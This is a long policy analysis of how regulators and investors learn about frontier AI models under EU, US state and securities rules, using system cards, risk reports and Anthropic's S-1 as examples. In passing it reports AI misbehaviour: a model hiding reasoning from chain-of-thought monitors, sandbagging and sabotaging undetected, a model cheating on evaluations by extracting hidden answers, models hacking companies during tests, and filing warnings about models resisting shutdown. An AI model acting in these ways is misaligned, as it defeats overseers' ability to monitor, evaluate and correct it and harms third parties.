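The second duty is to keep technical documentation of how the developer trained and tested the model. Developers have had to do this since August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the AI Office receives the documentation only on request. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and that the office can request documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. The notice makes these powers much more useful, because the office learns from it that there is a model to ask about. A developer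 might reply that it owes no documentation until the model is on the market.

The Model Report is the most detailed of these filings. It contains evaluation results and descriptions of the model's capabilities. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must give it to the AI Office by the time they place the model on the market. The code allows up to 15 more business days if the developer sends an interim report and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith. The developer must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the model has gained new tools or uses more computing power when it runs. As in the American states, the developer judges which changes are material.

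The compute threshold has attracted complaints but does not appear to have changed. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local companies, and that the Commission could do so alone through secondary legislation. The Commission listed a threshold review among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. A moderately higher threshold would not affect the strongest models, which are far above the current one, and would mainly reduce the number of notices the AI Office has to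 read.

### Does the EU Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

When a Model Report is due depends on whether a model used inside a company counts as being on the market, and the law is unclear. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the Act applies to developers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. For complete AI systems, it also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. A model running inside a company is not on the market in the ordinary sense.

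Recital 97 of the EU AI Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal deployments, because a company normally connects a model to tools and infrastructure before giving it real work. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. But the recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to build the next commercial model is probably "essential" in the ordinary sense of the word, but a recital only helps to interpret the law, and a developer could contest that reading.

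Kwon and Casper also say that the AI Office gets no Model Report on a purely internal model, because the code ties the report to placing the model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if using a model inside the company counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should be due then too. A company whose European staff never use the model would still have a good argument that it had placed nothing on the European market.

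### The federal rule that lapsed

The United States had its own early-notice rule for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training or planning to train models using more than 10^26 operations. The reports were to cover training plans, security against theft, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

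In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. A company would have had to declare any large training run under way or planned to start within six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Officials would have heard about specific runs before they began and could have followed up, which the state laws still don't provide for. The department had not finalised the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

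### Can a regulator ask about a model it has never heard of?

Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment creates a circular problem for regulators. An agency normally establishes that an activity is within its jurisdiction before demanding information about it. But with an internal model, only the company knows the facts that would establish jurisdiction, such as the training compute, capabilities and uses. The agency can't compel the company to reveal those facts without first establishing jurisdiction.

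Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but the department would have to know which companies to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model outside the company, which would not deter a company that never planned to do so. Kwon and Casper conclude that such a company could ignore the law for years unless an employee spoke up.

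New York requires large developers to identify themselves without waiting for a request, and Illinois will do the same, so regulators won't have to work out which companies to ask. Those companies are easy to identify anyway, because it is widely known which companies with frontier models earn more than $500 million a year. Start-ups are harder to spot. A start-up that trained an enormous model, kept it in-house and sold nothing would not have to register or produce a framework or quarterly summary in any of the three states, and officials might never learn that it had passed 10^26 operations. New York's law also covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a company trains a model in Texas, the law could still apply because its Manhattan office uses the model, but only the company would know that.

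The quarterly summaries go further, because the developer must send them without being asked and they concern models that outsiders may not know about. An official who read about a new internal model could at least ask about it. But the summary doesn't have to name any models, so the official may not realise there is a new one, and neither state expressly gives its office the power to demand the full assessment.

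The EU's notice is a better counterexample because it concerns a particular model and should arrive before the model can do anything. It works as long as the company intends to sell the model. A company that planned to keep the model to itself could argue that the Act didn't apply and no notice was due, which would leave the AI Office with the same circular problem.

State lawmakers could also address this circular problem directly by giving their AI office subpoena power. American courts often let an agency with that power demand facts to find out whether a company falls under its rules. Kwon and Casper's argument is therefore strongest as the narrower claim that regulators mostly know which companies are developing models but not which models they have, and can't tell whether a filing has left one out.

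### One model, four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer starts training a model on 27 September 2026 and already knows how large the run will be. The start date matters because the EU notice depends on it. The developer finishes training on 5 January 2027, starts using the model internally on 20 January and releases it on 1 June. It operates in all three states and has signed the EU code. It assesses the risks of internal use before 20 January and files its state summaries on the last day of each calendar quarter.

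| Law | Filing before release | Filing at release | Longest stretch with no report on the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Internal-use summary, 31 March | Transparency report, 1 June | 85 days |
| New York | Internal-use summary, 31 March | Transparency report, 1 June | 85 days |
| Illinois | Internal-use summary, 31 March | Transparency report, 1 June, with machine-readable risk summaries | 85 days |
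| EU | Notice to the Commission, by 11 October 2026 | Model Report, 1 June | 147 days |

The 85 days from the end of training to the first summary assume a cooperative developer. If the company had told California that it would report every December, the first filing about the model would be the transparency report on 1 June, 147 days after training ended. The same could happen in New York and Illinois only if their offices had agreed to the slower schedule. Even on the quarterly schedule, officials might not realise in March that the company had a new model, because the summary doesn't have to mention it.

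The AI Office would know by October that the model was coming, then wait 233 days for the Model Report unless it used its powers to request information sooner. If internal deployment counts as placing on the market, the report would be due on 20 January, 132 days earlier. If METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best models can manage, kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 2.3-fold in the 147 days between training and release. Under the Commerce Department's abandoned proposal, the first report could have come in the spring of 2026 if the company had planned the training run by then.

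The Illinois auditor would arrive in 2028 at the earliest. The state's framework duty also does not begin until that year, so the auditor might have no reason to look at how the company handled the model in January 2027.

If the developer cancelled the June release and kept the model for its own researchers, it would never have to produce a transparency report in any of the three states. On the narrower reading of EU law, it would never have to produce a Model Report either. The quarterly summaries would then be the only scheduled filings about the model for as long as the company used it.

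## What do developers publish voluntarily, and how promptly?

Developers publish far more about their models than California or the EU requires. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might be able to break into well-defended computer systems by itself. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, and no state filing about the model was due for weeks. Companies publish few voluntary reports that quickly, and they choose what to include in all of them.

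### The main kinds of report

The best-known voluntary publication is the system card, a developer's account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The longest cards go well beyond the risk summary that California requires at release. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model, published in late 2025, with Google's brief card for Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies mentioned some tests without giving the results. Anthropic also published a long card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. California's law arguably required some report because the partners were third parties, but a much shorter one would have met the requirement.

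Companies also write risk reports under their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets capability thresholds and describes how the company will respond when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several models. Its first part argues, in numbered claims, that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is unlikely. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage if one misbehaved. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. It includes notes on unreleased models, which system cards usually leave out.

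Developers less often announce a model's capabilities before releasing it. Some publish measures of how much AI contributes to their own research, such as OpenAI's estimates of the tasks its agents can complete. Finally, companies invite outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. Evaluators can also review a company's argument instead of testing a model. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

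### What an official can learn from one system card

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day it released the model. From the executive summary alone, an official could learn that Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones, and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as it does to Claude Fable 5.1. The model did at least as well as Claude Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new methods of attack. It was about as good as Mythos 5.1 at AI research, or slightly better, but still far from able to replace Anthropic's scientists and engineers.

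The summary also includes unflattering results. Opus 5.5 was worse than Opus 5 at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic's release post puts more emphasis on the model's record score in an automated test of its behaviour, so the card is the better source for officials.

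### What the official cannot check

Anthropic based its judgement on new weapons largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which it had already decided fell short of the threshold. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly and shared several of the same weaknesses. This is reasonable if the first decision was right, but any mistake in it carries over to the later model. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz describes the same reasoning in an earlier card and doubts part of it. Anthropic had pointed to the model's habit of wasting time, including eight idle hours in a 24-hour study that cost $10,000. He objects that a competent user would have noticed and tried again with better instructions. He also complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them, so the company has to rely on its impressions.

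The claim about AI research is even harder to check. Anthropic writes that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress, and that outside testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) says in its summary of the test that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, though an official might take Anthropic's statement to mean that METR had confirmed the claim. METR had access to the model through an interface for ten business days and based its capability testing on five tasks, one of them a budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It described the evaluation as preliminary and did not assess whether the model was aligned.

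Six weeks later, METR's much deeper study of Anthropic's internal data found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. An official reading the card's summary would have had little reason to expect this. The two findings are compatible because METR measured the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how much of a lasting speed-up is due to AI.

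Readers also cannot tell from a card which tests the company ran but left out. Anthropic openly limits its comparison with Mythos 5.1 to "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card", so the comparison does not cover any it did not report. A company can also be candid about its tests and still draw too strong a conclusion from them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praises that card as unusually thorough and open about its limits, but argues that some of the reassuring verdicts, including a "very low" rating for alignment risk, rely on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's findings in the same card put in doubt. The critique does not claim that the model was unsafe.

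### How quickly companies publish

OpenAI's Astra model is the strongest example in favour of voluntary reporting. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that after tests over the previous few days it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High" in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The announcement listed new security measures but gave no test scores. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet those measures, so staff were evidently already using the model.

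On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which included test results. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer.

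Release began two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. An official who had read the first announcement had 27 days' warning before the release, but only two days with the confirmed finding and the evidence for it.

OpenAI disclosed an important weakness in its safeguards for Astra only on the day of release. Many of OpenAI's safeguards depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection,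 and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. Two days earlier, OpenAI had listed chain-of-thought monitoring among Astra's protections without mentioning this weakness. It had promised more detail in the system card, and the results come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to hide. Still, an official judging the adequacy of the safeguards on 1 September would have lacked important information.

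Outside evaluations can take longer to be published. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added its time horizon to its public chart on 8 May, 38 to 68 days later. If horizons double every four months, those of the best models would have grown by 24% to 47% in that time. METR could report only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. It may have spent some of the delay working out what the result meant.

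| What the public learned in 2026 | Starting point | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra might be at the Critical level | OpenAI concluded this on 6 August | 7 August | 1 day |
| Astra was at the Critical level | OpenAI was still unsure on 7 August | 1 September | At most 25 days |
| Astra could sometimes evade monitoring | OpenAI gave no date for the finding | 3 September | Unknown |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Anthropic published the report on 10 February | 12 March | 30 days |
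| Mythos Preview's time horizon | METR tested the model in March | 8 May | 38 to 68 days |

METR can publish much faster when its results are part of a system card. Its summary for Opus 5.5 appeared in the card on release day. But METR had ten business days of access, so Anthropic had a version worth testing at least two weeks before release. Even a release-day card can therefore come late for an official worried about internal use.

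Cards also change after release. OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, on 22 September, 19 days after release, because it had set up the original test wrongly. On the same day, it noted changes to some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. An official who saved the first version of the card would be working from figures that OpenAI had since replaced.

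### How many companies report at all

OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more than most developers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies in 2026 and found a published safety result tied to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, about 1%, had a result at or before launch, and the other 22 had one only after people could already use the model. The review counted minor variants and flagship models equally, so the share among important models could be higher.

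Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for American companies in 2026. It would need a careful definition of a safety report. OpenAI covered two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to Astra's card, which one researcher might count as two reports and another as none. Length is a poor substitute for a count, though the differences are large. In April, Mowshowitz judged in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's card for that model was much thinner than Anthropic's usual ones.

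The broadest measure of company openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford have produced since 2023. It scores each company out of 100 on what it discloses about its flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) describes the second edition. Fourteen companies each prepared a report on their chosen model, the researchers scored it against a published standard for each indicator, and the companies could then dispute their scores. The process took three months. In response to the request, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16 indicators.

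The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13 companies, with average scores of about 75, 35 and 15, and reports that IBM scored highest.

The drop of 18 points probably overstates the decline. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track their use. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and because the total fell from 14 companies to 13, at least four others must have left. New entrants don't explain the whole drop, however. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, though the change in indicators affects that comparison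 too.

A regulator can learn from the index which companies tend to be open, but much less about which models are dangerous. Companies get credit for disclosing information on matters such as economic impact, so IBM's high score does not mean that officials know more about the most capable models. The index also comes out once a year and covers one flagship model per company, so it has no information on a model that appeared last month.

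### Who chooses the tests and the wording

A company that reports voluntarily decides which tests to run, what counts as a dangerous result and when to publish. It may also have a say in what outsiders write. METR drafted its summary on Opus 5.5, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI set stricter terms when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

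In that case OpenAI approved the publication of unfavourable findings. METR reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that its time horizon measurement depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. The approval counts in OpenAI's favour, but readers cannot know whether OpenAI asked METR to remove other passages.

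Companies can also rewrite the policies they report against. A new version of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety central to the policy. It also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Officials could therefore expect to read more about Anthropic's risks but have less assurance about what the company would do if those risks grew.

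Smaller changes can matter as much. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz examined a later revision, version 3.3, of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help people planning an attack. It must now be able to do the work of scarce human experts, which is a harder test to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card, and Mowshowitz objects to "clarification". There is a case for the new threshold if a shortage of experts is what stops most attackers, but he doubts that it is the only obstacle.

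The new wording affects what officials read in later cards. In September, Anthropic explained that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold partly because its failures limited its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". The model might also have fallen below the old threshold, but the card's summary doesn't cover that. The August risk report lists changes to this threshold, to the one for automating AI research, and to the rules on redaction, review and the dates each report covers. Anyone comparing Anthropic's verdicts over the year has to check which version of the policy each one used.

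Anthropic has committed to writing reports on sabotage risk, like the one in which it rated that risk for Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 first described the commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. A few days later the company changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that it was restoring the commitment's original wording. The word "frontier" lets the company decide that a capable but specialised model needs no report.

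California's rules on safety frameworks limit this freedom only slightly. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework separate from the RSP, so a promise that appears only in the RSP probably falls outside those rules.

### Voluntary reports and the legal minimum

Despite these weaknesses, an official who relied only on mandatory filings would know much less. If OpenAI had published nothing voluntarily, the first Californian filing to cover Astra might have been the transparency report at its release on 3 September. The next quarterly summary of internal risks would have come around 30 September, 54 days after OpenAI's first announcement, and would not have had to name the model. State filings don't have to include anything as specific as OpenAI's account of the two unknown flaws in V8.

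Companies also sometimes publish assessments that make them look worse. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic misalignment as "very low" in its card for Opus 5. After disclosing incidents involving its models, it raised the rating to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card keeps that rating without giving a probability, so an official can see that Anthropic has become more worried but not by how much. Publishing the rating also has legal consequences, because California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies even to voluntary claims.

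However, officials can't count on getting a warning next time. Next year, OpenAI could train a model as capable as Astra, wait until release day to disclose its hacking ability, and still meet California's deadline for the transparency report.

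## What do investors learn, and is it useful to a regulator?

Developers also disclose information to potential investors. To list on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, Anthropic had to publish a 335-page account of its business and the risks it faces. An official who read it would learn a lot about Anthropic's finances and computing power, but little about what its models can do.

### Interviews, leaks and announcements

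A company takes the least risk when an executive gives an interview. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference that annualized revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter. Outsiders can't check this figure because OpenAI is private and doesn't publish full accounts.

Leaks can be accurate. In late September, about four weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) described a draft that included a warning that models might try to "resist shutdown". According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), the published version confirmed a series of earlier Reuters stories. Officials couldn't have known when those stories appeared that they were accurate.

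Companies publish some financial figures under their own names when they announce funding. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and that its run rate had passed $47 billion that month. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so $47 billion means about $3.9 billion a month. Companies choose how to calculate it, and no auditor has to approve the result.

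Contracts for computing power are stronger evidence because the company has to pay. The other party may disclose them too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that a competitor's filing revealed a major Anthropic contract months before Anthropic published its own filing. The competitor was SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI.

### What the law makes companies disclose

US securities law centers on material facts, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The Supreme Court set that test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. Even an unlikely catastrophe can therefore be material. A 1% chance of an accident that wipes out a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's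 revenue in the third quarter.

Harm to other people is material to investors only if it affects the company. If an agent did $100 million of damage to a hospital's computers and Anthropic paid for all of it, the payment would be about 0.6% of one quarter's revenue. That is well below the 5% that accountants often use as a first rule of thumb, though the SEC's staff has warned since 1999 against relying on that rule alone. The larger a developer's revenue, the more damage it can pay for before the cost becomes material.

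But the reaction to an incident could cost far more than the bill. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. After that warning, Anthropic would struggle to argue that a serious incident with its own model was immaterial.

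A company selling shares to the public for the first time must file an S-1, which includes its accounts, a description of the business and risk factors. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), 147 days before the public version appeared. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) explains that a company must also publish its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. An official could compare the drafts to see which warnings Anthropic added over the summer.

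Investors can sue over a material false statement or misleading omission in an S-1 even if the company made an honest mistake. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. This gives the company, its directors and the banks a reason to check the document. SEC staff also comment on drafts, but they don't test models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

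After listing, a company files an annual report, the 10-K, and a quarterly report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. Under the SEC's usual deadlines, a newly listed company must file the 10-K within 90 days of the end of the year and each 10-Q within 45 days of the end of the quarter. Both reports must cover material changes in the company's risks.

Between these reports, companies have no general duty to disclose every material fact. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence, unlike a half-truth, is not a misleading statement under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous new capability the day after its shares started trading, it could probably wait 131 days to disclose it, until its first annual report is due on 31 March 2027. METR's time horizon has recently doubled in slightly less time than that.

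### The four-day rule

The main relevant exception is the rule that companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents within four business days. The four days start only when the company decides that an incident is material, but it must decide without unreasonable delay. According to CNA, the disclosure must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company's finances. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

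This rule is better than the state AI laws in one important case, the theft of model weights, which those laws don't require a company to report unless someone is hurt. Anthropic could hardly tell investors that such a theft was immaterial, because much of its value depends on those weights. California's officials might well learn about the theft from the SEC's website. But the US Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would seriously threaten national security or public safety, and might do so after a theft of frontier weights.

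The rule works badly when a developer's own agent hacks another company. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized event on or through a company's systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. When Claude models hacked three companies during tests, the main danger was to the victims' systems. Anthropic was still private then, but even a listed developer could argue that the rule didn't require it to report the hacks.

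### Facts and warnings in Anthropic's S-1

Risk factors take up 93 of the S-1's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The length is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, because a company can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a risk but is unlikely to lose one for warning of too many. Congress also gave listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public has even more reason to attach warnings to its plans.

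The table separates what Anthropic states as fact from what it says might happen on five subjects. It uses passages quoted in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, by Boston 25 News and in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The figures for code and compute come from the amended version Anthropic filed on 2 November, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

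| Subject | Stated as fact | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents | Recent cybersecurity incidents are an example of autonomy having unintended results | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| AI-led research | Models do a growing share of the company's research, including safety research. Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September | Misaligned models could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models |
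| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Evaluating new models | Models contribute to Anthropic's own research and development | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |
| Compute | Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure | It may not get enough compute to keep up with competitors |

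Only the code and compute entries include a date or an amount. An official who reads that models "increasingly" do the research can't tell whether they do a tenth of it or most of it.

A company can get into legal trouble by telling investors that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2018, Google found a bug that had exposed the data of people using its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, an appeals court let the case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic reduced that danger by citing real incidents, but officials had already learned about its models' break-ins months earlier from its voluntary reports.

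### What the system cards already covered

The passage on AI-led research is arguably the most important in the filing for a regulator, because a company that uses its models to check other models may stop noticing their faults. But Anthropic's system cards are more specific than the filing about how capable the models are, and the card for Haiku 5.5 includes an estimate of how much the company's progress has sped up. The 90% figure for code is a useful update on the figure of over 80% that Anthropic gave for May. But it doesn't show how much faster the work goes, because people may still spend most of their time deciding what to build and checking the result.

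Anthropic's August risk report is more detailed and more reassuring about hidden behaviour, while the S-1 is blunter about the outlook. The two are compatible, because monitoring can be adequate today and still get worse. A regulator could use the S-1 to ask Anthropic which of its measurements have already become less reliable.

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a third passage, which warns that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". This is a good reason not to trust any system card too much. But the warning would apply equally to every model Anthropic has released, so it doesn't help an official decide which one to worry about. The official needs the test results in the system cards for that.

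The S-1 is more informative about how Anthropic operates. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in embedded outside evaluators unilaterally, but will otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. An official negotiating a slowdown would want to know that.

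The filing also shows who could order a pause. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, while a trust with no financial interest in the company elects four of its seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust.

### Checking the revenue

The S-1 also lets readers check Anthropic's earlier financial announcements. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.56 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. The original S-1 left the run rate blank, but Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* gives a run rate of roughly $14 billion in February, and Anthropic announced $47 billion in May.

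If both figures are for the middle of the month and the run rate grew at a constant percentage rate throughout the half-year, it grew by about 50% a month. The run rate *t* months after 1 January was then 14 × 1.5^(*t* − 1.5) billion dollars a year. Dividing this by 12 gives revenue per month, and adding up the months gives the revenue.

| Period | Estimate from run rates | Revenue in the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
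| January to March | $3.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| April to June | $12.5 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Half-year | $16.2 billion | $16.3 billion |

The near-perfect match for the half-year is partly luck, because the estimate is too low for the first quarter and too high for the second. Still, second-quarter revenue works out at $46.2 billion a year, very close to what Anthropic claimed in the middle of that quarter, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated.

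This check verifies the company's finances, not its models' capabilities. Revenue can even be misleading about progress. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because customers disliked some of its models, and mentions a dispute about seasonal demand. An official who measured progress by revenue would have concluded that Anthropic was slowing down, but METR's study of the company's internal data found the opposite.

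### What compute spending predicts

Compute spending is a more promising signal, because developers buy chips before they train models. Before the S-1, InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* had counted just over $145 billion of disclosed commitments, without a figure for Google and Broadcom. The original S-1 listed contracts worth roughly $637 billion, and the amended one gave the total of $895.4 billion, which includes leases and deals signed after September. Some of the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay "regardless of actual usage", as Mowshowitz notes, so they are better evidence than a statement of plans.

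CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this money, about 8%, falls due within twelve months, and roughly half before the end of 2030. The sum for the next twelve months is almost three times Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic evidently expects to use far more compute very soon.

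Under the SpaceX contracts, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which SpaceX expected to do in December 2026. If Anthropic began a 100-day training run that month, the run would finish in March or April 2027, about five months after the S-1 appeared. The public gets very few other signals of a capability before it exists.

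However, outsiders can't tell what the chips are used for. Anthropic pools its capacity and moves it to wherever it is most productive, so the same chips may train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs much more than its long-term deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links that spending to the quarter's loss. An official could see that Anthropic needed chips urgently, but would have to ask whether it needed them for research or for customers.

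An official can't tell from these totals how many models Anthropic is training or how good they will be. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a chip costs $3 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (round numbers for an older generation of chips, not figures from the filing). A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, would then cost about $210 million. The SpaceX contracts alone would pay for about 15 such runs every month, which confirms what nobody doubted, that Anthropic is able to cross the threshold.

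The accounts also come out well after the money is spent. Anthropic's third-quarter figures appeared 33 days after the quarter ended, so the public waited four months to learn about spending in early July.

### Credible but general

False statements in investor filings can be very expensive, which gives filings an advantage over most of what developers publish. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist quoted by Boston 25 News, praises American markets for forcing companies to set out their risks clearly. His praise is fair for revenue and contracts, which accountants can check against invoices, but an auditor has no comparable way to check a statement about whether a model is aligned.

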